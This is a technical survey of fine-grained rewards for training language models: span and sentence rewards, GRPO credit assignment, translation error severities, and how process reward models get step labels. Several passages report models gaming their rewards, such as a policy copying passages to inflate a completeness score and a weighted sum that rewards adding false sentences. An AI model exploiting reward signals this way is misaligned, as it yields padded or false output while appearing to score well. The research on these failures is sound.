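| Reward models used | Clauses scored relevant | Sentences scored true | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance model | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality model | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness model | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

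Without the relevance model, the language model exploited the completeness model by copying long stretches of the passages. Its completeness score nearly tripled, but the answers' word overlap with human-written ones (ROUGE) fell from 44.3 to 38.5. Without the factuality model, its answers were short and no longer relied on the passages. One answer put the cost of raising the *Costa Concordia*, the cruise ship that capsized in 2012, at about $2 billion. According to the passages, that was the total cost of the disaster, including compensation for the victims.

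Even with all three models, a weighted sum can favor an answer with a false claim over a shorter one that is entirely true. Under the main weights, and leaving out completeness, each relevant clause earns 0.3, and each sentence earns 0.5 if it is true and loses 0.5 if it is false. An answer of three relevant, true sentences of one clause each therefore earns 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. An answer of five relevant one-clause sentences, one of them false, earns 4 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 3.0, because the extra true sentences outweigh the false one. A false sentence can also raise the total by itself, since relevance is rewarded per clause and factuality per sentence. With two relevant clauses, it earns 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = +0.1. The true version would earn 1.1, so the model still gets more reward for stating the fact correctly, but it gets slightly more for writing the false sentence than for stopping.

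Wu and colleagues plotted the three rewards separately and found that they compete, which the total alone would not show. The relevance reward rose for the first 250 steps and then fell, while completeness fell at first and then rose. Only factuality improved throughout.

### Scoring qualities without locating the faults

Annotators can also rate several qualities separately while still judging the answer as a whole. In HelpSteer2, a 2024 dataset from Nvidia, they score each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model can learn to predict all five scores, and the trainer then picks a weight for each in the reward, including a negative one for verbosity if short answers are the goal.

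ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, predicts a score for each quality and uses a small network to weight the scores according to the prompt. Safety, for example, matters more in a question about mixing medicines than in a request for a limerick. The network learns these weights from overall preferences, so it can also learn the raters' biases, such as a preference for longer answers. HelpSteer3, the 2025 successor to HelpSteer2, replaces the five ratings with an overall preference between two answers and the annotators' written reasons.

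Rubric-based rewards, which spread in 2025 and 2026, replace the fixed qualities with criteria written for each prompt. For the Moon question, a rubric might give five points for saying that the Moon rotates once per orbit, three for explaining the role of the Earth's gravity, and two for staying under ten sentences. A language model usually checks each criterion, and the points for those met are added up to give the reward. A rubric can penalise an omission, such as gravity, which a marked span can't do because there is no text to mark. However, the total doesn't show which sentence lost the points.

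*AnchorCredit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how training on such a total can penalise correct reasoning. The paper studies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets the result as its advantage. In the paper's main task, a model looks at a product and predicts its packaged weight, its dimensions and whether it can be folded for shipping. If an answer scores one point below average on weight, one point below on dimensions and one point above on foldability, its total is one point below average. Training then makes the correct reasoning about foldability less probable.

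To fix this, Li and colleagues use the model's attention weights, which indicate what earlier text it drew on when it wrote each predicted value. Reasoning sentences linked to foldability get the foldability advantage, and likewise for the other properties. Compared with plain GRPO, this reduced the total error in weight from 30.9% to 25.1% and in dimensions from 22.5% to 19.7%. Averaged over three training runs, the gains were smaller, at 2.3 and 1.1 points. Giving the separate advantages only to the reasoning produced nearly the whole gain, while giving them only to the predicted values barely helped. For a model that reasons before it answers, it may therefore be more useful to assign credit to the earlier reasoning than to the visible error.

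Their results also show one quality falling while others improve. An alternative method that filters out answers with conflicting rewards cut the weight error to 27.4%, but its F1 score for foldability was 78.2, compared with 89.6 for plain GRPO. A developer who needed all three predictions would learn more from the separate scores than from a total.

The mismatch gets worse as an output covers more things. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* reports that, with credit spread evenly, most of the credit on a token comes from rewards unrelated to it, and that this share grows with the number of rewards. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SD-GRPO*, derive a formula for answers with several separately checked segments, such as descriptions of several pictures:

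average squared mismatch = 2 × (1 − κ)

The mismatch is the difference between the advantage the whole answer gets and the advantage a segment would get on its own, and κ is the correlation between the two. If the segments' rewards are independent and equally variable, and the whole answer's reward is their average, κ is 1 divided by the square root of the number of segments. The mismatch is then 0.85 for three segments and 1.24 for seven.

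Kim and colleagues remove the mismatch by giving each segment its own advantage. In their picture-description task, this raised a measure of similarity to human descriptions by 1.2 to 2.8 points, with larger gains when there were more pictures. But when the segments depended on each other, as the captions for the parts of one scientific figure do, averaging each segment's advantage with that of the whole answer worked best. Some of the credit that looks misplaced therefore reflects how the segments fit together.

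### Severity as a reward in translation

Translation researchers could turn marked errors into rewards without collecting new labels because they already had models that predict error spans and their severity. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used xCOMET, which marks minor, major and critical errors in a translation, following the MQM severity levels. They gave every word in a marked span the number assigned to that severity, gave every other word the number for correct text, and trained the translation model on these rewards with PPO.

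The numbers matter a great deal. Ramos and colleagues tried five sets of them on English–French translation with one model and measured the results with COMET22, an automatic metric where higher is better. The model scored 86.01 before reinforcement learning.

| Set of rewards | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| MQM weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
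| MQM weights, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| Their own | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Their own, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

Only Ramos and colleagues' own set improved on the starting point. The standard MQM weights, which evaluators chose to produce stable rankings, gave no gain. The researchers attribute this to abrupt jumps between the weights, which can make training unstable. But the last set in the table also changes gradually, and it did no better than the right-or-wrong set. That may be because it penalizes every word, including the correct ones, so shorter translations lose less reward. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and the comparison covers only one language pair.

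Word-by-word rewards can also make the penalty for an error depend on how many words are marked. Under the MQM scheme that Freitag and colleagues used, a major error loses five points whether it covers one word or four. If each word in the span gets −5, the four-word error loses 20. Annotators or models that mark longer spans would therefore produce heavier penalties for the same mistakes.

In the paper's own results, word-level rewards beat sentence-level rewards on most automatic metrics, but human raters saw less difference. Two professional translators scored 200 English–German segments from 0 to 100. One gave the word-level system an average of 66.9 and the sentence-level system 66.8, while the other gave them 56.1 and 57.6. On a second set, which included much longer passages and used a stronger model, the word-level system averaged 82.6, which was 2.3 points above the sentence-level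 system, and its advantage was clearest on the longer passages. The automatic metrics may overstate the method's advantage because several of them resemble the one that supplied the rewards.

More detailed rewards don't always help. *Text2Grad* (2025) turns written criticism into rewards for particular spans. On a dataset of summaries, rewarding every token did substantially worse than rewarding selected spans. Concentrating the reward on the nouns and verbs in a span also did worse than spreading it equally over all the words. Spans based on human criticism did better than the token-by-token reward but worse than spans based on a model's criticism.

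### Training on the marks themselves

A reward model can introduce its own errors. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) instead train a translation model directly on human MQM annotations from WMT's 2020 and 2021 campaigns. The data contain about 28,000 English–German and 31,000 Chinese–English translations by other systems, in which professional translators marked errors.

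The method treats three parts of a translation differently. Up to the first error, the model learns to imitate the text, as in ordinary training. For each marked span, it learns to make the whole span less probable, using a loss called unlikelihood:

loss for a span = −w × log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the model generates the whole span given the preceding text, and w is 5 for a major error and follows the usual MQM weights for minor ones. A major error with a probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of 5 × 0.69 = 3.5. If training reduces that probability to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.5. The method ignores correct text after the first error, because that text continues from a mistake the improved model shouldn't make. In the Moon answer, it would ignore sentences eight to ten.

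The researchers apply the loss to the span as a whole because some of its tokens may be correct. In their example, a system wrote "a blessing in disguise" where the source meant "a blessing in adversity", and the model split "disguise" into the tokens "dis" and "guise". After "a blessing in dis", the token "guise" correctly completes the word, so the model should learn to avoid only "dis".

Suppose the model gives "dis" a probability of 0.4 and then "guise" a probability of 0.99. A separate loss on each token would push "guise" down about two and a half times as hard as "dis", because the push grows with the token's probability. A single loss on the whole span instead pushes each token down in proportion to one minus its probability, which is 0.6 for "dis" and 0.01 for "guise", so training acts almost entirely on the token where the wrong word began. This matters for human marks in general,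 because annotators highlight words or phrases without knowing which token started the mistake.

On the WMT 2023 test set, the method significantly beat all the alternatives for English–German, and no alternative was significantly better for Chinese–English. The alternatives included ordinary training on all the translations, training on only the error-free ones, and DPO on pairs ranked by their total MQM scores. The tests used two automatic metrics, one of which was trained on the same WMT annotations. Another limitation is that a model trained on other systems' mistakes gets no feedback on mistakes that only it makes.

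Sentence labels can also correct a fault in DPO, which makes every sentence of the preferred answer more probable and every sentence of the rejected one less probable, whether the sentence is true or false. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, leave out the sentences that would teach the wrong lesson:

loss = −log σ(β × (M(preferred) − M(rejected)))

M(preferred) is the sum of log(P / P_start) over only the true sentences of the preferred answer, and M(rejected) is the same sum over only the false sentences of the rejected answer. P and P_start are the probabilities of a sentence under the current and starting models, and β is a constant. Ordinary DPO uses the same formula but includes every sentence.

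A model that detects false sentences, rather than people, provided the labels. It labelled several answers to each question, and the answers with the highest and lowest shares of true sentences became the preferred and rejected ones. On new questions, the share of true sentences from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, rose from 49.2% to 68.4% after training with ordinary DPO and to 77.5% with the mask.

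However, the model that supplied the training labels also made this measurement. With FactScore, a separate method that checks individual facts, the mask added only about two points, 25.6% against 23.4%. On a different task, biography writing, FactScore rose from 30.3% before training to 39.4% after it. But correct facts per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2, while incorrect facts fell from 31.6 to 15.2. The trained model became more accurate partly by making fewer claims. A score based only on the share of true sentences rewards this change.

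### What developers use now

Much of today's training still starts from a single reward for the whole output. GRPO works this way in its standard form, and Kim and colleagues describe it as a frequent choice for leading language models. Most of the newer methods keep a GRPO-style algorithm but change how it distributes credit. Li and colleagues list several from 2026 that link rubric scores to particular tokens or reasoning steps, either with a separately trained model or by asking a language model which step each criterion concerns. Programs or models usually supply the judgements in these methods, whereas Wu and colleagues collected theirs from people.

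*TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes open translation models trained with five kinds of reward. Two of them mark spans. One is a model trained on human MQM annotations from WMT's 2020 to 2023 campaigns, and the other penalises wording that a native speaker wouldn't use. The other three score the whole translation. Training adds the span-level and whole-translation advantages together, so if a translation has an advantage of +0.5 overall and a word in it has −1 for an error, that word gets −0.5 and the others keep +0.5.

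The team used the standard MQM weights, which had given Ramos and colleagues no improvement. The choice of weights may matter less here because the model also receives whole-translation rewards, so the span rewards are no longer its only training signal.

Professional translators then marked errors in the output for ten language pairs. The largest TranslateGemma model did better than Gemma 3, the general model it came from, in seven pairs and about equally well in the pairs that translate into German. It did worse from Japanese to English, with an error score of 13.4 against 11.6, because it mistranslated more names. The contribution of the span rewards to these gains is unknown, because the team also trained the model on a large set of new translations before the reinforcement learning, and the report does not compare it with a version trained without the span rewards.

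## Where do step-by-step correctness labels come from?

A process reward model learns from worked solutions in which each step has a label. People can label the steps, but this takes expertise and time, so researchers also generate labels automatically by sampling many continuations of an unfinished solution, prompting another language model to judge each step, or running a proof checker. These sources often give the same step different labels, partly because they make mistakes and partly because they measure different things.

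### Two meanings of "correct"

A step is valid if what it states is true and follows from the earlier steps. A step keeps the answer reachable if a solver who continues from it can still get the right answer. Most steps have both properties or neither, but some have only one.

A language model can still reach the right answer after an invalid step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu et al., 2026) gives an example in which a model has to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The model correctly divides by 3 and 7, which leaves 481, but then treats 481 as prime, which is invalid because 481 = 13 × 37. If it never checks that step, its final answer is 3 + 481 = 484. If it later tries dividing by 13, it can correct itself and give the right answer, 3 + 37 = 40.

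Conversely, on a very hard problem, every attempt to continue from a flawless opening may fail. Xie and colleagues argue that only validity should count as correctness, because reachability, unlike validity, depends on who continues the solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that some process reward models estimate the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer, although its own model estimates validity.

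Labelling instructions often combine the two. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) asked annotators to find the first "major mistake", defined as a step with incorrect information or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. "481 is prime" is a major mistake on both counts, because it is false and the model has to take it back to reach 40. Programs that sample continuations count a continuation as a success even if the model reaches 40 by taking the claim back.

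Some labeling instructions consider more than whether a step is true or leads to the right answer. *VersaPRM* (2025) also requires a good step to be easy to check, and it counts a step as bad if verifying it takes extensive effort. A good step may head in the wrong direction if the approach is logical, and it may correct an earlier mistake. A true step that only repeats earlier information gets the middle grade, "OK".

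### Labelling up to the first error

Annotators usually stop at the first error. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step before the first major mistake as correct and the rest as incorrect, so each label shows whether the solution is sound up to that step. *AutoPRM* (2024) follows the same rule. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) also stops at the first incorrect step but leaves the later ones unlabelled.

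Gadetsky and colleagues use the convention because "correct" becomes ambiguous after an error. For example, Anna and Ben gave different labels to the sound addition to a wrong result.

Lightman and colleagues had two other reasons for stopping at the first error. They wanted a fair comparison between step labels and labels for final answers. For a correct solution, both kinds of label show that every step is right. For an incorrect one, step labels up to the first error add only its location. Stopping there also keeps the work for human labellers about the same, because a person without an answer key has to find the first mistake anyway to know that the solution is wrong.

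The convention suits older models better than newer ones, which often go back and correct themselves. If a model calls 481 prime and factors it two steps later, Uesato and colleagues' rule marks the correction as incorrect, and Lightman and colleagues' rule leaves it out of the data. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore train a reward model to predict two numbers for each step: the probability that it breaks sound reasoning and the probability that it repairs faulty reasoning. The score then carries over from step to step:

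P(sound after the step) = P(sound before) × (1 − break) + (1 − P(sound before)) × repair

Suppose the solution is sound with probability 0.95 before the step "481 is prime", and the model assigns that step a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0. The score falls to 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. If the next step factors 481, with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9, the score rises to 0.19 × 0.95 + 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.91. Without the repair term, it would be 0.18.

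Gan and colleagues used the scores to guide a search for solutions to maths problems. The search got 72.2% of answers right with the repair term and 68.9% without it. However, the method can learn little from human labels because public datasets contain few labelled steps after an error. The researchers therefore had to use a language model to label the examples on which they checked the break and repair predictions.

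### Labels from people

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind collected step labels on solutions to grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Annotators saw each problem with a reference solution and a solution by a language model with 70 billion parameters. To focus the annotators on informative cases, the researchers chose problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and took three solutions to each. They then removed about 20% of the data, which came from annotators who agreed poorly with others or from ambiguous problems, leaving 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

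They trained a process reward model on these labels and an outcome reward model on whether each solution's final answer was right. The language model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem. The researchers added up the reward model's scores for solutions with the same final answer, then chose the highest-scoring solution among those with the answer that had the highest total.

| How they chose the solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a mistake in the reasoning |
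|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reward models helped a great deal, and they hardly differed. The reasoning error rates are also uncertain. The process reward model's rate is 0.5% if two annotators must both find a mistake and 6.5% if one is enough.

One reason for the small gap is that the outcome reward model had learned something about the correctness of steps. Its scores agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on, though the researchers warn that this may be specific to their dataset. Another reason is that the researchers had few human labels, so they started the process reward model from the finished outcome reward model. The experiment therefore measures how much roughly 10,000 step labels add to a model that has already learned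 from outcomes.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more labels on harder problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line. Annotators labelled a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, for example if it was subtly misleading or technically valid but a poor suggestion. The neutral label let the researchers decide later whether to count ambiguous steps as good or bad.

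The researchers gave annotators solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model. They chose these over a random sample because a reward model learns little from obvious mistakes, and the model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions. They retrained it several times during collection and used each new version to choose the next solutions.

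Testing this selection method with human annotators was too expensive, so the researchers used a large process reward model to label the solutions instead. Smaller models learned about 2.6 times as efficiently from selected solutions as from random ones. In the same test, retraining the model that did the selecting was unstable and brought no gain. The selection also biases the dataset heavily towards wrong answers, so researchers who reuse it should not treat it as a sample of typical solutions.

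To score a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiply the predicted probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 give a score of 0.60, but if one of them is at 0.10 instead, the score drops to 0.06. The product also penalises length, since twenty steps at 0.95 score only 0.36.

On 500 test problems, the process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2%. It beat both the outcome reward model and majority voting however many solutions there were to choose from, and its lead grew as that number increased. On 234 recent exam questions in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition maths, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

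These two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome reward model's training set was more than ten times as large, but it didn't include the carefully selected solutions. For a cleaner comparison, the researchers trained small models on identical solutions and changed only the labels, which again came from the large process reward model. Step labels produced better reward models at every dataset size. This is good evidence that labels that locate errors improve a reward model, though the labels here were a model's imitation of human judgement.

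The two studies reached different conclusions about how much step labels help, but Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many labels. On easy problems, a solution with the right final answer usually has sound reasoning too, so step labels add less. This explanation fits both studies, but neither varied problem difficulty separately from the number of labels.

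### Counting right answers from each step

Wang, Li and colleagues proposed a way to do without annotators in *Math-Shepherd*, from 2024. To label a step, a program cuts the solution off after it, has a language model continue from there N times, and checks how many continuations reach the known right answer. Researchers call this a Monte Carlo estimate, the usual name for an estimate by random sampling. It comes in two forms:

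soft label = number of right answers / N

hard label = 1 if at least one answer is right, otherwise 0

Suppose N is 8 and the model continues from three different steps, with the results below.

| Step | Valid? | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10101 = 3 × 7 × 481" | Yes | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| "481 is prime" | No | 3 | 0.375 | 1 |
| A sound opening to a much harder problem | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

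Five of the continuations from "481 is prime" use that false claim and answer 484. The other three factor 481 as 13 × 37 and reach the correct answer, 40, so the step gets a hard label of 1 even though it is invalid. The valid step in the last row gets a 0 because the model isn't good enough to finish the problem from there.

More samples don't solve this. If a model has a 10% chance of recovering from an invalid step, at least one of 8 continuations will succeed 57% of the time (1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 0.57). With 64 continuations, at least one will almost certainly succeed, so adding samples makes the hard label more likely to mark the invalid step correct. The soft label gets more precise, but it approaches the chance of recovery, 0.1, which depends on the model as well as the step. If a better model recovers 90% of the time, the soft label for the same mistake approaches 0.9.

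Xie and colleagues used part of PRM800K to test how often hard labels match human ones. Label accuracy ranged from 61% to 67% across the seven models used to write the continuations. Stronger models didn't produce better labels. A specialised maths model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 65.5%, while a general model with 32 billion reached 63.1%. Xie and colleagues report that the estimates deviated from human labels whatever the sampling budget, as the arithmetic above suggests.

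The deviation is an error only if the label is supposed to measure validity. A measure of reachability may be preferable for deciding which partial solutions are worth continuing with a particular model.

A program can reduce the damage by measuring how the success rate changes from one step to the next. In the table, the rate falls from 0.75 to 0.375 after "481 is prime", which shows that the step did harm even though its hard label is 1. A 2024 method by Setlur and colleagues adds this change to the soft label. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) also labels steps by their relative progress, but uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 for the first step and for any step that follows a success rate of zero.

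### Finding the first error by halving

Checking every step of a 16-step solution with a wrong answer takes 128 continuations at 8 per step. OmegaPRM, which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs far fewer because it searches only for the first error and halves the remaining range of steps with each check.

Suppose the error is in step 11. The program first samples continuations from step 8. Some reach the right answer, so it searches the later steps. None succeed from step 12, so the error is somewhere in steps 9 to 12. Some succeed from step 10 and none from step 11, which identifies step 11 after four checks and 32 continuations. A solution twice as long needs only one more check, so the saving grows with length. OmegaPRM runs this procedure inside a tree search and keeps the sampled continuations as new branches, which also get labels.

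The halving works only if no continuation succeeds after the first error. If the model can recover from "481 is prime" and reach the right answer, the program will label that step correct and mark a later step as the first error. *MM-PRM* (2025), which applies step labels to maths problems with pictures, rated tree search the most effective source of automatic labels, but the assumption behind the halving is weaker for models that often correct themselves.

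### Model judges and proof checkers

A language model can also read a solution and judge directly whether each step is valid, without needing continuations. But it may miss the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the solution.

In a 2025 paper on the lessons of developing process reward models, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept a Monte Carlo label only if a model judge agreed with it, which they call consensus filtering. If two sources are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, they agree on 68% of steps, and their shared label is right 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68 = 0.94). If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every step, and the accuracy stays at 80%. Filtering therefore works best with sources that make mistakes for different reasons, as a judge and a sampling program probably do. It also discards disputed steps, and some of those will be the difficult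 ones that are most useful for training a reward model.

Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, apply a similar idea to biology, where experts can't label millions of reasoning steps. A typical question asks whether reducing the activity of one gene in a line of liver cells changes the activity of another. Chan and colleagues collect labels for each step from a model judge under three different prompts and from Monte Carlo estimates, and take the majority label. They also measure how much these sources agree on each step and on the 20 most similar steps from other solutions. A step's label is probably reliable if the sources agree on both the step and its similar steps. They then select a balanced mixture from the groups these two measures define, because the reward model would learn little from only the steps the sources easily agree on.

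A program can label the steps of a mathematical proof. Lean is a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from Lean to train a model that reads proofs in ordinary language. These labels don't depend on a model's judgment or on a known final answer, which many proofs don't have. But a person or program must first translate each step into Lean, and if the translation changes the step's meaning, Lean will check a different step.

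### Cheaper and cleaner labels in 2026

Several methods from 2026 try to fix particular weaknesses of Monte Carlo labels. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, avoid sampling continuations. They ask how much a step changes the probability that a model gives to the right answer, compared with plausible wrong ones:

step reward = change in log P(right answer) − average change in log P(wrong answers)

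Suppose that after the step "481 is prime", the model's probability for the right answer, 40, falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and its probability for the only wrong answer in this example, 484, rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The log probabilities change by −1.39 and +1.79, and the step reward is the first change minus the second, −3.18. The model reads the answers without writing solutions, and labelling took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than Monte Carlo estimates. The method still needs the right answer, and it measures reachability, meaning whether a step brings the model closer to that answer.

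Xie and colleagues also sample continuations, but they use a language model to check whether each continuation that reached the right answer did so by revising the step in question. If so, it counts as a failure. In the example with 8 continuations, all three successes revised "481 is prime", so the hard label changes from 1 to 0. With one of the general models, this check raised label accuracy, measured against human labels, from 61% to as much as 71%.

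Xie and colleagues make their second correction during training. They train a reward model on the cleaned labels, use it to score the same steps, and replace any label that differs from its score by more than a threshold. This can fix the labels of valid steps that got a 0 only because the continuations failed. It could also entrench the reward model's mistakes, and they rely on the first correction having removed most of the noise.

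Gadetsky and colleagues need neither step labels nor right answers. For each possible location of the first error, they insert a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the error, then multiply the probabilities that a language model gives to these signs. Suppose a three-step solution gets plus signs with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5. A first error in step two scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, one in step one scores 0.1, and one in step three or no error at all scores 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135, so the most plausible first error is in step two.

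The method scores several solutions together, because models judge more reliably when they can compare, and trains a reward model to find the most plausible set of error positions. The score could become very high when the reward model placed every solution's error at the same position, regardless of where the real errors were, so the method needed a correction.

### Which labels find the errors that people find?

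ProcessBench, a 2024 test by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, contains solutions by various models to problems from four datasets, ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. It labels each solution with the position of the first error or as error-free. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a reward model's accuracy at finding the exact first error in flawed solutions and its accuracy at accepting correct ones. The reward model from *Math-Shepherd* accepted 91.7% of correct solutions to grade-school problems but found the first error in only 32.4% of flawed ones, for an F1 of 47.9.

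The table gives F1 averaged over the four datasets, as the 2026 papers report it. The average for Gadetsky and colleagues is calculated from their four separate scores.

| Model | Source of the step labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model by Lee and colleagues | Monte Carlo | 27.7 |
| Reward model by Xie and colleagues | Monte Carlo | 30.4 |
| *Math-Shepherd* | Monte Carlo | 31.5 |
| Reward model by Lee and colleagues | Likelihoods | 34.6 |
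| Reward model by Xie and colleagues | Monte Carlo without self-corrections | 44.3 |
| Reward model by Gadetsky and colleagues | A model's own probabilities, no answers | 48.4 |
| Reward model by Xie and colleagues | Monte Carlo without self-corrections, then relabelling | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as judge | None | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Monte Carlo with consensus filtering | 73.5 |

Plain Monte Carlo labels do worst in three separate studies. These within-study comparisons are the most reliable part of the table, because base models and amounts of data differ across studies. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was trained on 1.5 million consensus-filtered examples and Xie and colleagues' models on 128,000 examples, so the gap between them can't be attributed to filtering alone. ProcessBench also favours labels that measure validity, because its annotators marked errors rather than steps that lowered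 the chance of a correct answer.

Human labels work well given how few there are. Gan and colleagues trained a small model on a fifth of PRM800K, and it scored 58.3 on ProcessBench. A version trained only on whether solutions ended correctly scored 56.2, and one trained on both scored 65.8. Removing the repair term lowered the score by only 1.3 points here, perhaps because ProcessBench tests only whether a model finds the first error.

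A better score on ProcessBench doesn't guarantee better choices among finished solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues had ten reward models each choose the best of eight solutions by the same language model. The reward models' training labels came from people, Monte Carlo estimates, consensus filtering, final answers or no outside source. On average over three maths tests, all ten got between 60.0% and 60.8% of answers right, while a perfect chooser would have reached 69.1%. *Math-Shepherd* got 60.4% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 60.6%, despite the large gap between them in finding errors. A reward model can reject a bad solution by giving it a low score, even if it blames the wrong step. The differences in the table do matter to an annotator or developer who needs to know exactly which step failed. Choosing among finished solutions doesn't test whether they also matter when step scores are used as training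 rewards.

### Steps in an agent's run

An agent that uses tools takes steps such as searching the web, opening a file or running a program, and these steps are often neither true nor false. Opening an irrelevant file wastes time and may mislead the agent, but it isn't a mistake in the way that 13 × 37 = 471 is. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut, and that researchers therefore have to estimate it from how the run ends.

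People can still try to name the step where a run failed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Annotators recorded the responsible agent and the step with the decisive error. They defined this as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This reachability test is hard for annotators because they must imagine how the rest of the run would have gone.

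The best automatic method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. In *TRAIL*, another 2025 dataset, people marked the location and type of errors in 148 runs by agents that answered research questions or fixed software. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so these scores don't show the limit of current models.

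Newer work mostly uses models to label agents' steps and has people check a sample. In *PRO-Step* (2026), QwQ-32B labels the steps another language model takes to search for documents, reason about them and answer a question. The researchers labelled 50 runs by hand under the same criteria and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of steps. In a second check, QwQ-32B's agreement with a stronger model varied by kind of step. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the judge had to decide whether the reasoning added useful new information. Only a tenth of the checked steps were intermediate reasoning, so they barely affect the overall figure.

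*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* reports similar agreement for a model that writes software tests meant to reveal a bug. Its researchers inspected 450 step labels and kept 404, or 90%. Xie and colleagues found only 61% to 67% agreement for Monte Carlo labels in maths, but they compared those labels with ones that people had made independently. The software researchers instead started from the existing labels and corrected those they thought wrong. Reviewers who see a proposed label tend to accept it, so 90% is probably an overestimate.

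*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces judgement with a program that checks each step against a declared description of its inputs and outputs. The check needs no annotators, and the model can't raise its score with persuasive text. But a search for the wrong thing can still pass if it returns a list of documents in the right form.

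## Does locating the fault make learning faster?

Fine-grained feedback could speed up learning in two ways. It can add information, because a label on sentence seven of the Moon answer gives details about that sentence that an overall score of 6 out of 10 doesn't. It can also place the reward next to the words it applies to instead of at the end of the text, which might let a model learn from fewer examples even if the total reward stayed the same.

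The question-answering results of Wu and colleagues don't isolate the effect of where feedback is placed, because the fine-grained and preference-trained models learned from different judgements. Another experiment in the paper comes close to isolating it.

### The same total in smaller pieces

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, a language model from 2019, to continue prompts that tend to provoke offensive text from it. The continuations had at most 48 tokens. Perspective, a program trained on millions of human annotations, scored their toxicity from 0 to 1. In the holistic version, the model got one reward at the end:

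reward = 1 − toxicity of the whole text

In the sentence version, it got a reward after each sentence:

reward for a sentence = toxicity before the sentence − toxicity after it

Suppose the toxicity score is 0.10 before the model has written anything, and the model then writes three sentences.

| Text so far | Toxicity | Reward for the latest sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | None |
| One sentence | 0.12 | −0.02 |
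| Two sentences | 0.60 | −0.48 |
| Three sentences | 0.55 | +0.05 |

The three rewards add up to −0.45, which is the toxicity at the start minus the toxicity at the end, because the scores in between cancel. The holistic reward for the same text is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, which is 0.9 higher. The difference would be the same for any other text, since the starting score doesn't depend on what the model writes. Both versions therefore favour the same texts, as long as the trainer doesn't discount later rewards. The sentence version only moves the penalty to sentence two, which raised the toxicity.

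| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large before this training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Trained with one reward per text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Trained with one reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

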